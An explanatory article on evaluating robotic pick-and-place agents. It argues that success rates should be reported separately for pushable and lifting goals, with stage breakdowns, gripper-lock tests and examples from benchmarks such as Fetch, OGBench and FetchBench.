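The evaluator should first record, at every step, the block's height and whether both fingers are holding it. The greatest height during the episode is more useful than the final height, because a block the robot lifts and then drops ends up back on the table.

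Tipping the block can raise its centre slightly without lifting it. Even when the block balances on a corner, its centre is only 1.8 cm higher than at rest, so a threshold of 3 cm rules out tipping. Other tests use different thresholds. *MolmoB0T* (2026) counts an object as picked up if it is at least 1 cm above its starting height and only the robot supports it. *AeroManip-VLA* uses a rise of 5 cm in one of its experiments.

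In simulation, the evaluator can detect a grasp from the contact forces. *AeroManip-VLA* treats a grasp as intact while both fingers press on the object with more than 0.1 newtons and the gripper stays within 6 cm of the planned grasp point. On a physical robot without force sensors, the evaluator can measure the gap between the fingers instead. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) counts an object as held if the gripper closes on it but stops before closing fully. In the Fetch test, the fingers should stop about 5 cm apart when they close on the block.

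Both records are necessary because a robot can hold the block without lifting it. If it drags the block along the table, its score looks like that of a robot that only pushes, but it has already learned to grasp and may be close to learning to lift. If the block rises without a two-finger hold, the robot may have scooped it up or knocked it into the air.

If the robot moved the block without holding or lifting it, it pushed the block, though perhaps by accident. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes real pushes from failed grasps that happen to move the object, which are common with cups. In the Fetch test, a command to close the fingers just before the block slides away suggests a failed grasp.

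When there are several objects, the evaluator also has to record which one the robot handled. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 trained policies in simulated scenes where an instruction specified one object among several. In 84.6 percent of the failures, the robot moved a wrong object by more than 5 cm, and according to the gripper records it had usually grasped a wrong object. More training in grasping would have helped these policies little, because their main problem was choosing the right object.

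### Where the block ended up

The second check splits the final distance between block and target into a horizontal and a vertical part:

horizontal error = √[(x − x\*)² + (y − y\*)²]

vertical error = z\* − z.

Suppose the target is 20 cm above the table. A pusher leaves the block on the table, 1 cm to the side of the point beneath the target. Its horizontal error is 1 cm and its vertical error is 20 cm, so the block ends up just over 20 cm from the target. Another robot lifts the block to within 1 cm of the right height but carries it 20 cm too far to the left. The block ends up the same distance from the target, but this robot can lift and has trouble with direction.

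A pusher won't always leave the block beneath a raised target. The sparse reward gives it no incentive to bring the block closer to a lifting goal, but it may do so anyway if it treats the raised target like a table goal. An agent that never moves would leave the block within 5 cm of the point beneath the target in 6.9 percent of episodes. If the block ends up that close in, say, 80 percent of the failed lifting goals, the agent is clearly steering it there.

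A dropped block can also land beneath the target, so the evaluator should check both the final error and the block's greatest height. If the block rose 18 cm and finished on the table, the robot dropped it. If the block was still in the air and moving toward the target at the last step, the robot probably ran out of time, and a rerun with a longer time limit would confirm this. *AeroManip-VLA* also separates timeouts from physical failures such as drops and collisions.

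A negative vertical error means the block finished too high. The physical robot that stopped in mid-air would have produced one, since its target was on the table.

### Locking the gripper

Logs record what the agent did, but they don't show whether it could have succeeded without grasping the block. To test this, the evaluator can rerun the table goals with the fingers locked shut, using the same setting as FetchPush, so that the gripper can push the block but not hold it. The targets and starting positions should be the same as in the first run.

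Two hypothetical agents each reach 86 of 95 table goals in the ordinary test. With the gripper locked, one still reaches 83, so it doesn't need to grasp. The other reaches only 10, which suggests that it normally carries the block. An agent that did nothing would reach about 7.

An agent that normally pushes the block with open fingers might also fail when its fingers are locked closed, so a drop in the score doesn't prove that the agent was grasping. Closed fingers are a narrower tool than open ones, and locking them changes the finger positions in the agent's observation. The evaluator can run the goals again with the fingers locked open, so that they can surround the block and drag it but can't squeeze it. If the agent succeeds this way, it wasn't relying on a firm grasp.

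A high score with the gripper locked shows that the agent can push the block, but the agent may still have carried it in the original run, when its fingers were free. Only the log of that run can show which method it used.

In *Uni-PNP*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move objects to target positions and orientations. In one experiment, they started with targets in which the object was in a stable resting pose, then switched to arbitrary targets. The policy reached a success rate of 69.98 percent in the first phase but made no progress after the switch. They explain that the policy could reach stable targets by keeping its gripper closed and repositioning the object through contact with the table, so it never learned to control an object in its grasp.

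This plateau has much the same cause as the one suspected in the Fetch test, but it occurs at a higher success rate because every target in the first phase allowed the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by training agents first on smaller objects that were easy to grasp, then on objects that the gripper couldn't pick up directly. These agents succeeded 76.39 percent of the time on the harder objects.

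### Success at each stage

The fourth check combines the records into a table of stages. For each stage, the evaluator divides the number of episodes that completed it by the number that completed the previous stage. The table shows two invented agents, E and F, that each reach 38 of 95 lifting goals, or 40 percent.

| Stage | Agent E: episodes | Agent E: share of previous stage | Agent F: episodes | Agent F: share of previous stage |
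|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | – | 95 | – |
| Touched the block | 90 | 95% | 92 | 97% |
| Held it with both fingers | 45 | 50% | 88 | 96% |
| Lifted it at least 3 cm | 43 | 96% | 81 | 92% |
| Within tolerance at the last step | 38 | 88% | 38 | 47% |

Agent E's main weakness is grasping. It reaches the block in almost every episode but grasps it in only half of those, and once it has grasped the block it usually succeeds. Agent F grasps and lifts well but fails in more than half of the episodes in which it has lifted the block. The other checks can help explain why. If the block finished on the table in 35 of these 43 failures, F mostly needs a firmer grip, but if the block was usually in the air and off to one side, F needs to steer better.

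Multiplying an agent's four percentages gives its overall success rate on these goals. If E grasped the block every time it touched it and the later percentages stayed the same, it would reach 76 of the 95 goals, or 80 percent. The later percentages might fall, though, because they describe only the episodes in which E grasped the block, and these may have been the easy ones. New grasps in awkward positions might slip more often.

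Success rates for later stages are also based on fewer episodes. E's 88 percent comes from 43 episodes, so its 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 76 to 95 percent. A push-only agent never holds the block, so the table should show "no data" for its later stages, because a zero would suggest that the agent had tried to place a block in the air and failed.

Researchers report stage results in different ways. *AffordSim* (2026) gives the share of all attempts that complete a stage and every stage before it. Two of its policies picked up objects in 90 to 100 percent of attempts on most tasks, but the rates fell to 26 to 68 percent for pouring and 10 to 47 percent for hanging a mug on a rack. *DuoBench* (2026) plots the share of attempts that ended in each stage, with 15 physical attempts per policy and task. Agent E's lifting score would be 96 percent in the table above, 45 percent by *AffordSim*'s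 method and 2 percent by *DuoBench*'s. To interpret a stage score, readers need to know which attempts it counts and what total they are divided by.

### Two examples of stage scores

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) reported stage scores for a robot that had to find an object in an apartment, pick it up, find a given piece of furniture and place the object on it. In 20 physical episodes, the version with learned skills completed these stages 14, 9, 6 and 4 times, for an overall success rate of 20 percent. Roughly a third of the attempts that reached each stage failed there, so no single stage accounted for the low overall rate.

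The benchmark also includes a partial score, which is the average of the four stage rates. The best system in simulation, which received perfect labels for the objects it saw, completed 14.8 percent of the tasks but had a partial score of 48.3 percent. Someone who saw only the partial score might think that the robot finished almost half of its tasks. The benchmark uses this score only to break ties, and overall success requires all four stages. An evaluator who reports the average as the main result hides which stages failed, which the separate rates were supposed to show.

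In *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2025), a robot had to take a requested object out of clutter and bring it within 5 cm of a point in space. The paper uses only two scores, one for lifting the object and one for reaching the goal. In simulated tabletop scenes, the best policy, which received exact information about the objects from the simulator, lifted the object in 94.2 percent of attempts and reached the goal in 89.8 percent. The weakest camera-based policy lifted the object in 67.3 percent and reached the goal in 64.9 percent.

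Assuming the robot had lifted every object that reached the goal, both policies completed 95 to 96 percent of the attempts in which they lifted the object, so almost all of the gap between them arose before or during the lift. The scores don't show why lifts failed, so Mosbach and Behnke also watched recordings of the policies that used simulator information. Most failures involved objects hard to grasp, such as knives, and some occurred when a larger object covered a small one.

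### Labelling failures automatically

Watching recordings becomes impractical with thousands of episodes. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) uses rules to label each simulated episode from a list of events, such as touching, grasping or dropping the object. If the robot touched the object and nothing else happened, the label is "can't grasp". If it grasped the object and lost it for good, the label is "drop failure". If it was still holding the object when time ran out, it was too slow.

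The labels showed why a policy trained on many objects did so badly with a cracker box, which the gripper can grasp only along its shortest side. In one household task, the policy picked up the box in 29 percent of episodes, collided too hard in 35 percent and couldn't grasp it in 28 percent. A policy trained only on the box succeeded in 72 percent, and its grasping failures fell to 2 percent. Collisions were still common, at 17 percent, so they became the next problem to work on.

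Shukla and colleagues labelled successes as well. In their placing task, a robot could release the object near the goal or drop it from farther away. They trained one policy on examples of placing and another on examples of dropping. The first placed the object about three times as often as it dropped it, and the second dropped it about twice as often as it placed it. Their success rates were 46 and 49 percent, so it would have been hard to tell from the scores alone that the robots behaved differently.

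*AeroManip-VLA* applies similar labels to flying robots. Its failure analysis covers 440 episodes of a grocery task, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning never picked up the bowl. The policy also failed in 48 percent of episodes with a can of potted meat, but in at most 11 percent with any other object. In about 50 episodes, 48 of them with the bowl, the robot reached the planned grasp position and never closed its gripper. The paper's expert controller picked up the same bowls in 79 percent of episodes, so the task was feasible, but the policy hadn't learned to close the gripper on a bowl.

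The paper also examines failures during transport and release. After each successful pick, the same expert controller carried the object to its destination, so differences in transport mostly came from the quality of the grasp. In a second task, tidying a house, transport failed at most 0.9 percent of the time after a pick by the expert or by a policy trained to imitate it, but 16.7 percent of the time after a pick by the reinforcement-learning policy. These grasps were good enough to count as successful picks but too poor for transport, so improving them would also improve the transport score.

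At the release stage, the reinforcement-learning policy opened its gripper while still moving at 0.20 to 0.25 metres per second, whereas the expert nearly stopped first. In the tidying task, 57 percent of the cracker boxes the policy released then toppled. The results come from only one training run per skill, so other runs of the same algorithm might fail in different ways.

Stage labels can also show what further training changed. *RoboHarness-RL* compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning. The number of failed episodes in which the robot never closed its gripper, or never placed an object it was holding, fell from 58 to 8. In 88 percent of the failures that remained after training, the robot had grasped and placed an object, but the result didn't pass the benchmark's check. Most of the remaining problems were therefore in the final placement or the choice of object.

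### When a push should count as success

Stage scores can undercount successes when a robot solves the task in an unexpected way. *Sparse2Act* (2026) counts a bin-picking attempt as successful only if the robot approaches the object, grasps it, lifts it and places it at the target, in that order. An attempt that got the object to the target without lifting it would count as a failure.

Such a rule would be a mistake for a table goal in the Fetch test, because the task is to bring the block to a point, and a push does this as well as a carry. The final distance should decide whether an episode succeeds, and the stages should only help explain the result. *MolmoB0T* similarly requires a lift for its "pick" task, but when the robot has to put one object next to another on the same surface, only the final positions matter, so a push could pass.

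Even on a lifting goal, a two-finger grasp is usual but not required. A robot might scoop the block up on one finger and reach the target, and a table with a fixed order of stages could not classify that episode. *AeroManip-VLA* instead records when each event first happened, without assuming a set order. In the Fetch test, the evaluator can list successes without a two-finger hold separately and watch a few of them, since the grasp detector may have missed a hold in some.

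Sometimes the method is part of the task. If someone tells a robot to push a cup, picking it up is wrong, and *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* doesn't count a lift as a push. Shukla and colleagues preferred placing to dropping because a dropped object might break, even though their simulator doesn't model breakage. An evaluator who cares about the method should write it into the definition of success before the test and apply that definition to every agent.

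## Reporting results by goal type and comparing agents

Evaluators who test each goal type separately should publish the results in a form readers can adapt to their own purposes. Someone who wants a robot to clear tables needs different numbers from someone who wants it to fill shelves, and neither can get those numbers from an average.

### What a report should contain

A good report on a pick-and-place test gives:

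- the goal distribution, with the weight of each goal type, the tolerance and the rule for counting a success
- the success rate and the number of episodes for each goal type
- the results for each seed
- the scores of simple reference agents, such as a perfect pusher and an agent that never moves
- the weighted average

The table is an invented example for the Fetch test. A training method produced five agents from five seeds, and each agent attempted the same 95 pushable goals and 95 lifting goals.

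| Goal type | Weight | Episodes per seed | Success for seeds 1 to 5 (%) | Mean | Perfect pusher | Agent that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushable goals | 5/9 | 95 | 96, 93, 95, 92, 97 | 94% | 100% | 7% |
| Lifting goals | 4/9 | 95 | 0, 0, 82, 0, 85 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | – | 190 | 53, 51, 89, 51, 92 | 67% | 56% | 4% |

The mean score is 67 percent, but no agent came within 10 points of it. The median is 53 percent, which alone would suggest that the method only teaches pushing. The results by seed show that three agents only push, while two have also learned to lift. The reference scores show that 53 percent is close to the best an agent can do by pushing alone.

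The report should state the tolerance in centimetres, because a bare number or a formula can mislead. *GCHR* (2025), a paper on a new training method, gives the tolerance of the Fetch tasks as 0.05, but its reward formula compares this number with the squared distance. If the formula were taken literally, a block 22 cm from the target would count as a success, and the push-only ceiling would rise to 75 percent. The square is probably a notation error.

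### One learning curve for each goal type

A learning curve can show the same detail if it has one line per goal type and a separate plot for each seed. In an invented plot for seed 3, the line for pushable goals climbs from 7 to 90 percent in the first 15 epochs. The line for lifting goals stays at zero until epoch 30 and then rises to about 80 percent. The weighted average is therefore flat at 50 percent between epochs 15 and 30 and then climbs again. In the plot for seed 1, the lifting line stays at zero throughout.

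The overall curve can also stay flat while an agent's skills change. Suppose an agent's success on pushable goals falls from 90 to 72 percent while it learns to reach 22.5 percent of lifting goals. Its weighted average stays at 50 percent, so someone watching only that number might stop training just as the agent starts to lift.

These plots require few extra episodes. With 20 lifting goals per epoch, an agent that reaches one lifting goal in five will succeed at least once in 99 percent of epochs.

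### When the average favours the wrong agent

Consider two more invented agents. Agent G succeeds on 98 percent of table goals and 10 percent of raised goals. Agent H succeeds on 60 percent of table goals and 44 percent of raised goals. Their overall scores depend on how many of the goals are raised:

| Share of raised goals | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 60% |
| 25% | 76% | 56% |
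| 50% (standard test) | 54% | 52% |
| 75% | 32% | 48% |
| 90% | 19% | 46% |
| 100% | 10% | 44% |

G leads H by two points on the standard test, but H is more than twice as good for a robot that mostly puts things on shelves.

To find where the order changes, let w be the share of raised goals. G scores 98 − 88w percent and H scores 60 − 16w percent, so they tie when 38 = 72w, or w is about 53 percent. The standard test is just below this point, and G ranks first on it only because the test's designers chose an even split. If each agent were tested on 190 random goals from the standard test, H would beat G by luck in about a third of comparisons.

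Changing the mix of goals can change which agent has the higher average success rate only if each agent is better at one type of goal. If one agent is better at both types, it has the higher average at every mix, and a reader can choose between the agents without knowing how the robot will be used.

Reweighting assumes that the success rates within each group stay the same in use, which may be wrong if the groups are too broad. G's results are what we would expect from an agent that only pushes, so if the raised goals in use are shelves 20 cm above the table, G will reach none of them. With 90 percent of goals on such shelves, it would score 10 percent instead of the 19 percent calculated by reweighting. Splitting the goals into those that can be reached by pushing and those that require lifting avoids this error. H reaches about 42 percent of the lifting goals if it reaches the lowest raised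 goals as often as table goals.

Reweighting can also make a score less precise. With 95 table goals and 95 raised goals, H's equally weighted score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If raised goals count for 90 percent of the score, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, because the score then depends mostly on the 95 raised-goal episodes.

The separate rates also suggest using both agents. A program that gave table goals to G and raised goals to H would succeed 71 percent of the time on the standard test, far more often than either agent alone.

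### A real change of order in OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested six algorithms that learn from recorded data instead of from their own attempts. Each task has five fixed test goals, and the main result is the average success rate over the five. An appendix gives the rate for each goal.

In one task, a robot arm has to arrange a cube, a drawer, a window and two lock buttons in a given way. The table shows the results for two of the algorithms, GCIQL and HIQL, averaged over eight seeds.

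| Goal | GCIQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 40% |
| 2 | 82% | 40% |
| 3 | 72% | 36% |
| 4 | 8% | 55% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |
| Average | 51% | 38% |

GCIQL averages 51 percent across the five goals, but it usually reaches the first three and almost never reaches the other two. HIQL, which chooses intermediate goals on the way to the final one, does much better on goals 4 and 5. It would lead overall if those two goals made up more than about 57 percent of the test instead of 40 percent.

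The averages hide even more in a puzzle that the robot solves by pressing buttons. On one version, GCIQL and another algorithm both averaged 19 percent because each solved one of the five goals 97 percent of the time and never solved the other four. Park and colleagues wanted at least one task of every type on which the best current algorithm scores 20 to 30 percent, to leave room for improvement. But an algorithm can score 20 percent by mastering one goal and failing the other four, which leaves no room to improve on the goal it has mastered.

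Sometimes the average is a fair summary. When the robot had to move a single cube, GCIQL averaged 68 percent, and its rates for the five goals were all between 61 and 71 percent. Readers can tell this case from the others only because the appendix gives the rate for each goal.

### Difficulty levels in the Real Robot Challenge

For the 2020 Real Robot Challenge, Max Planck Society's *Source code for trifinger_simulation.tasks.move_cube* defines four difficulty levels for moving a small block:

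1. The target is a random position on the table.
2. The target is a fixed point above the centre of the table, 5 cm higher than the block's resting position.
3. The target is a random position between 0 and 9 cm above the resting height.
4. The target is a random position in the air, and the block must also have a given orientation.

The code measures an error instead of counting successes. For the first three levels, it divides the horizontal distance by 39 cm and the vertical distance by 10 cm, and averages the two. A robot that only pushes, but does so perfectly, would have an error of zero at level 1 and 0.25 at level 2.

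Level 3 separates pushing from lifting less clearly, because some of its targets are barely above the table. The perfect pusher's average error would be 0.225, slightly lower than at level 2, even though level 3 is supposed to be harder. If an evaluator turned the errors into successes with a tolerance of 1 cm, the pusher would reach one ninth of the level 3 goals. Even with separate levels, evaluators therefore still need to check which goals a simple skill can reach. Every target at level 4 is at least 3 cm above the resting height, but half of the level 4 score depends on orientation, so errors at levels 3 and 4 aren't directly comparable.

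### Tables, shelves and baskets in FetchBench

Han, Defay and colleagues (2024), in *FetchBench*, studied robots that take an object out of a cluttered scene. On a physical robot, the overall success rate was 21 percent, but they also reported the rate for each kind of place:

| Where the object was | Trials | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a table | 52 | 38% | 20 |
| On a shelf | 83 | 13.3% | 11 |
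| In a basket | 32 | 12.5% | 4 |
| All | 167 | 21% | 35 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because the number of successes must be whole. The total is 35 out of 167, or 21.0 percent, which matches the published average. The published failure percentages also correspond to whole numbers of the 132 failures. Han and colleagues attribute 25.8 percent to poor grasps (34 failures), 27.3 percent to motion planning (36) and 23.5 percent to unexpected collisions (31). In the other 31, the software proposed no grasp.

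Half of the trials were on shelves, so the average is closer to the shelf rate than to the table rate, and it describes none of the three places well. A buyer who relied on it would underestimate the robot's success rate on tables by almost half. On shelves, the buyer would expect 21 successes in 100 attempts and get about 13. There were only 32 basket trials, so the true rate for baskets could be anywhere from 5 to 28 percent, and the results don't show whether baskets are harder than shelves.

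The same method succeeded in 13 percent of simulated tasks. The two averages don't establish that the physical tests were easier, because the tests had different mixes of goal types. The simulated test had 1,526 tasks on tables, 2,724 on shelves, 891 in baskets and 859 in drawers, while the physical test had no drawers and a larger share of tables. One would have to compare the simulated and physical success rates separately for tables, shelves and baskets.

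As a reference, Han and colleagues also gave the standard software known good grasps and an exact model of the scene, and it succeeded in 67 percent of the simulated tasks. The best method without this help reached 20 percent. Better perception and grasp prediction could therefore raise the success rate a lot, but the standard software still failed about a third of the tasks even with this help.

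### How papers from 2025 and 2026 report pick-and-place

*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* tests a method that uses the symmetry of tabletop tasks, which stay essentially the same when everything is rotated together. The paper measures success on 50 random goals at points during training and plots one curve per method for FetchPickAndPlace, averaged over four seeds. About 22 of every 50 goals would have been lifting goals, so the researchers could have plotted separate curves for lifting and non-lifting goals without running more episodes.

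They did run a separate test of unfamiliar goals, using agents trained only on goals in one quarter of the workspace. According to the text, the test goals came from the whole workspace, but according to a caption, they came from outside the training quarter. If the test covered the whole workspace, an agent that had learned nothing about the other three quarters could still score 25 percent.

*Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) trains agents that combine several reusable skills. Its best method reached 90 percent on FetchPush and 42 percent on FetchPickAndPlace, which the paper describes as the only meaningful success rate on that task. An agent that pushed equally well in the pick-and-place test but never lifted anything would score 50 percent, so the 42 percent is not evidence of lifting.

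The average is much more informative when it is close to 100 percent. In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026), an ordinary agent with hindsight relabelling succeeds about 97 percent of the time on the Fetch test, so it must reach at least 93 percent of lifting goals. The paper compares this agent with versions that handle the decision to grasp separately from the arm's movement. Two of them reach the same success rate in about half the training time. The gain probably comes mainly from lifting goals, since grasping matters most for those, and a curve for each goal type could confirm this.

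Other recent papers divide their results in different ways:

- *AeroPlace-Flow* (2026) tested a flying robot that places objects. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, and the paper lists 4 successes on a tabletop, 4 next to another object, 4 in stacking and 3 on a shelf.
- *Efficient Alignment of Unconditioned Action Prior for Language-conditioned Pick and Place* (2025) has separate tests for picking, placing and doing both, and includes both familiar and unfamiliar objects.
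- *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026) separates tasks with two objects from tasks with three.
- *MolmoB0T* sets a different success rule for each kind of task. Putting an object into a container, for example, counts only if the container supports at least half of the object's weight and hasn't moved more than 10 cm.
- *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* reports the same 20 physical episodes at three tolerances. Its best method succeeded in 50 percent at 3 cm, 60 percent at 5 cm and 75 percent at 10 cm.
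- *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) changes one condition at a time and keeps the rest of the scene as close as possible to the training data.
- *AeroManip-VLA* recommends reporting results by type of object, as in its own failure analysis.

The first four of the ten papers listed report results separately for different kinds of goal or task. The three that use the Fetch test don't separate table goals from raised goals in their main results. Ten papers are too few to show what is typical in the field, but they suggest that researchers are more likely to separate goals when the test already gives them different names. "Tabletop" and "shelf" look like different tasks, whereas the Fetch test's distinction is hidden in the code that chooses the target position.

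*AeroPlace-Flow* seems to have run only five trials in each situation, so its lower count for shelves could easily be chance.

### What an average is good for

If the test goals match the work a robot will do, and all failures are equally bad, the average is what a user needs to know. In a workplace where half the goals are on the table and half are raised as they are in the Fetch test, agent G would complete more jobs than H, even though G never lifts anything.

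An average over a fixed set of goals also makes it harder to pick favourable results. Park and colleagues offer single-goal versions of their tasks and name a default goal for each, partly to save computation. On goal 2, the default for the task with the drawer and the window, GCIQL beat HIQL 82 percent to 40 percent, but on goal 5 it lost 1 percent to 20 percent. A researcher free to choose the goal could make either algorithm look better. Someone who reports every goal and the average can't do this, as long as the weights in the average were fixed before the test.

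Averages also make long comparisons easier to read. Six algorithms on the benchmark's 85 datasets produce 510 average scores, and listing every goal separately would take 2,550 scores. It makes sense to put the averages in the main table and the scores for each goal in an appendix, as Park and colleagues did.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, accept that averages allow quick comparisons but argue that they conceal where systems fail. Their main example is software that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy. It misclassified 34.5 percent of women with darker skin but only 0.8 percent of men with lighter skin. They point out that the same software would be much more accurate on a test with only light-skinned faces. A pusher's score likewise rises when a test has more table goals.

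They also describe an AI system that screened for breast cancer better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. As with agents G and H, the separate results suggest that the system and the radiologists could complement each other.

### The worst group as an alternative

An evaluator could rank agents by their success rate on their worst goal type instead of by their average. H would then beat G by 42 percent to zero, because G reaches no lifting goals. A weighted average can never be lower than the lowest rate in it, so H will succeed at least 42 percent of the time on any mix of pushable and lifting goals, as long as its rates within the two groups stay the same. That makes the worst-group score a good choice when nobody knows how the robot will be used, or when failing at one type of goal would be dangerous.

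The lowest success rate across goal types is a poor measure of progress. An agent that improved from 60 to 98 percent on table goals but still couldn't lift would get no credit. If one group of goals is infeasible, every agent scores zero. In the button puzzle where two algorithms averaged 19 percent, all six algorithms would tie at or near zero, although some had learned one goal and others had learned none.

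The worst-group score also depends heavily on chance and on the number of groups, since the lowest of many rates tends to be low even if the agent has no weak group. Two worst-group scores are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same groups with the same number of episodes.

The Fetch test has only two main goal types, so there is little reason to choose between reporting the average and reporting the worst group. The success rate for each type fits on one line, and readers can calculate either summary from the two rates.

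### Publishing the result of every episode

Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by features likely to affect performance, design tests that vary those features systematically, and publish the result of every test case with a description of the case. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4 percent of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

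They acknowledge that this may require labeling thousands of test cases by hand, that detailed tables take up space, and that searching many small groups can turn up patterns that are only chance. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, adds in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publishing habits can't solve the whole problem because so much AI development happens in companies.

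Labelling takes almost no extra work in the Fetch test, since the simulator already records the target's height and the block's starting position. The complete results for five seeds, with 190 episodes each, would fit in a 950-line file. A reader who plans to use the robot mostly for shelves could use that file to recalculate the scores for shelf-height targets without running the agents again.
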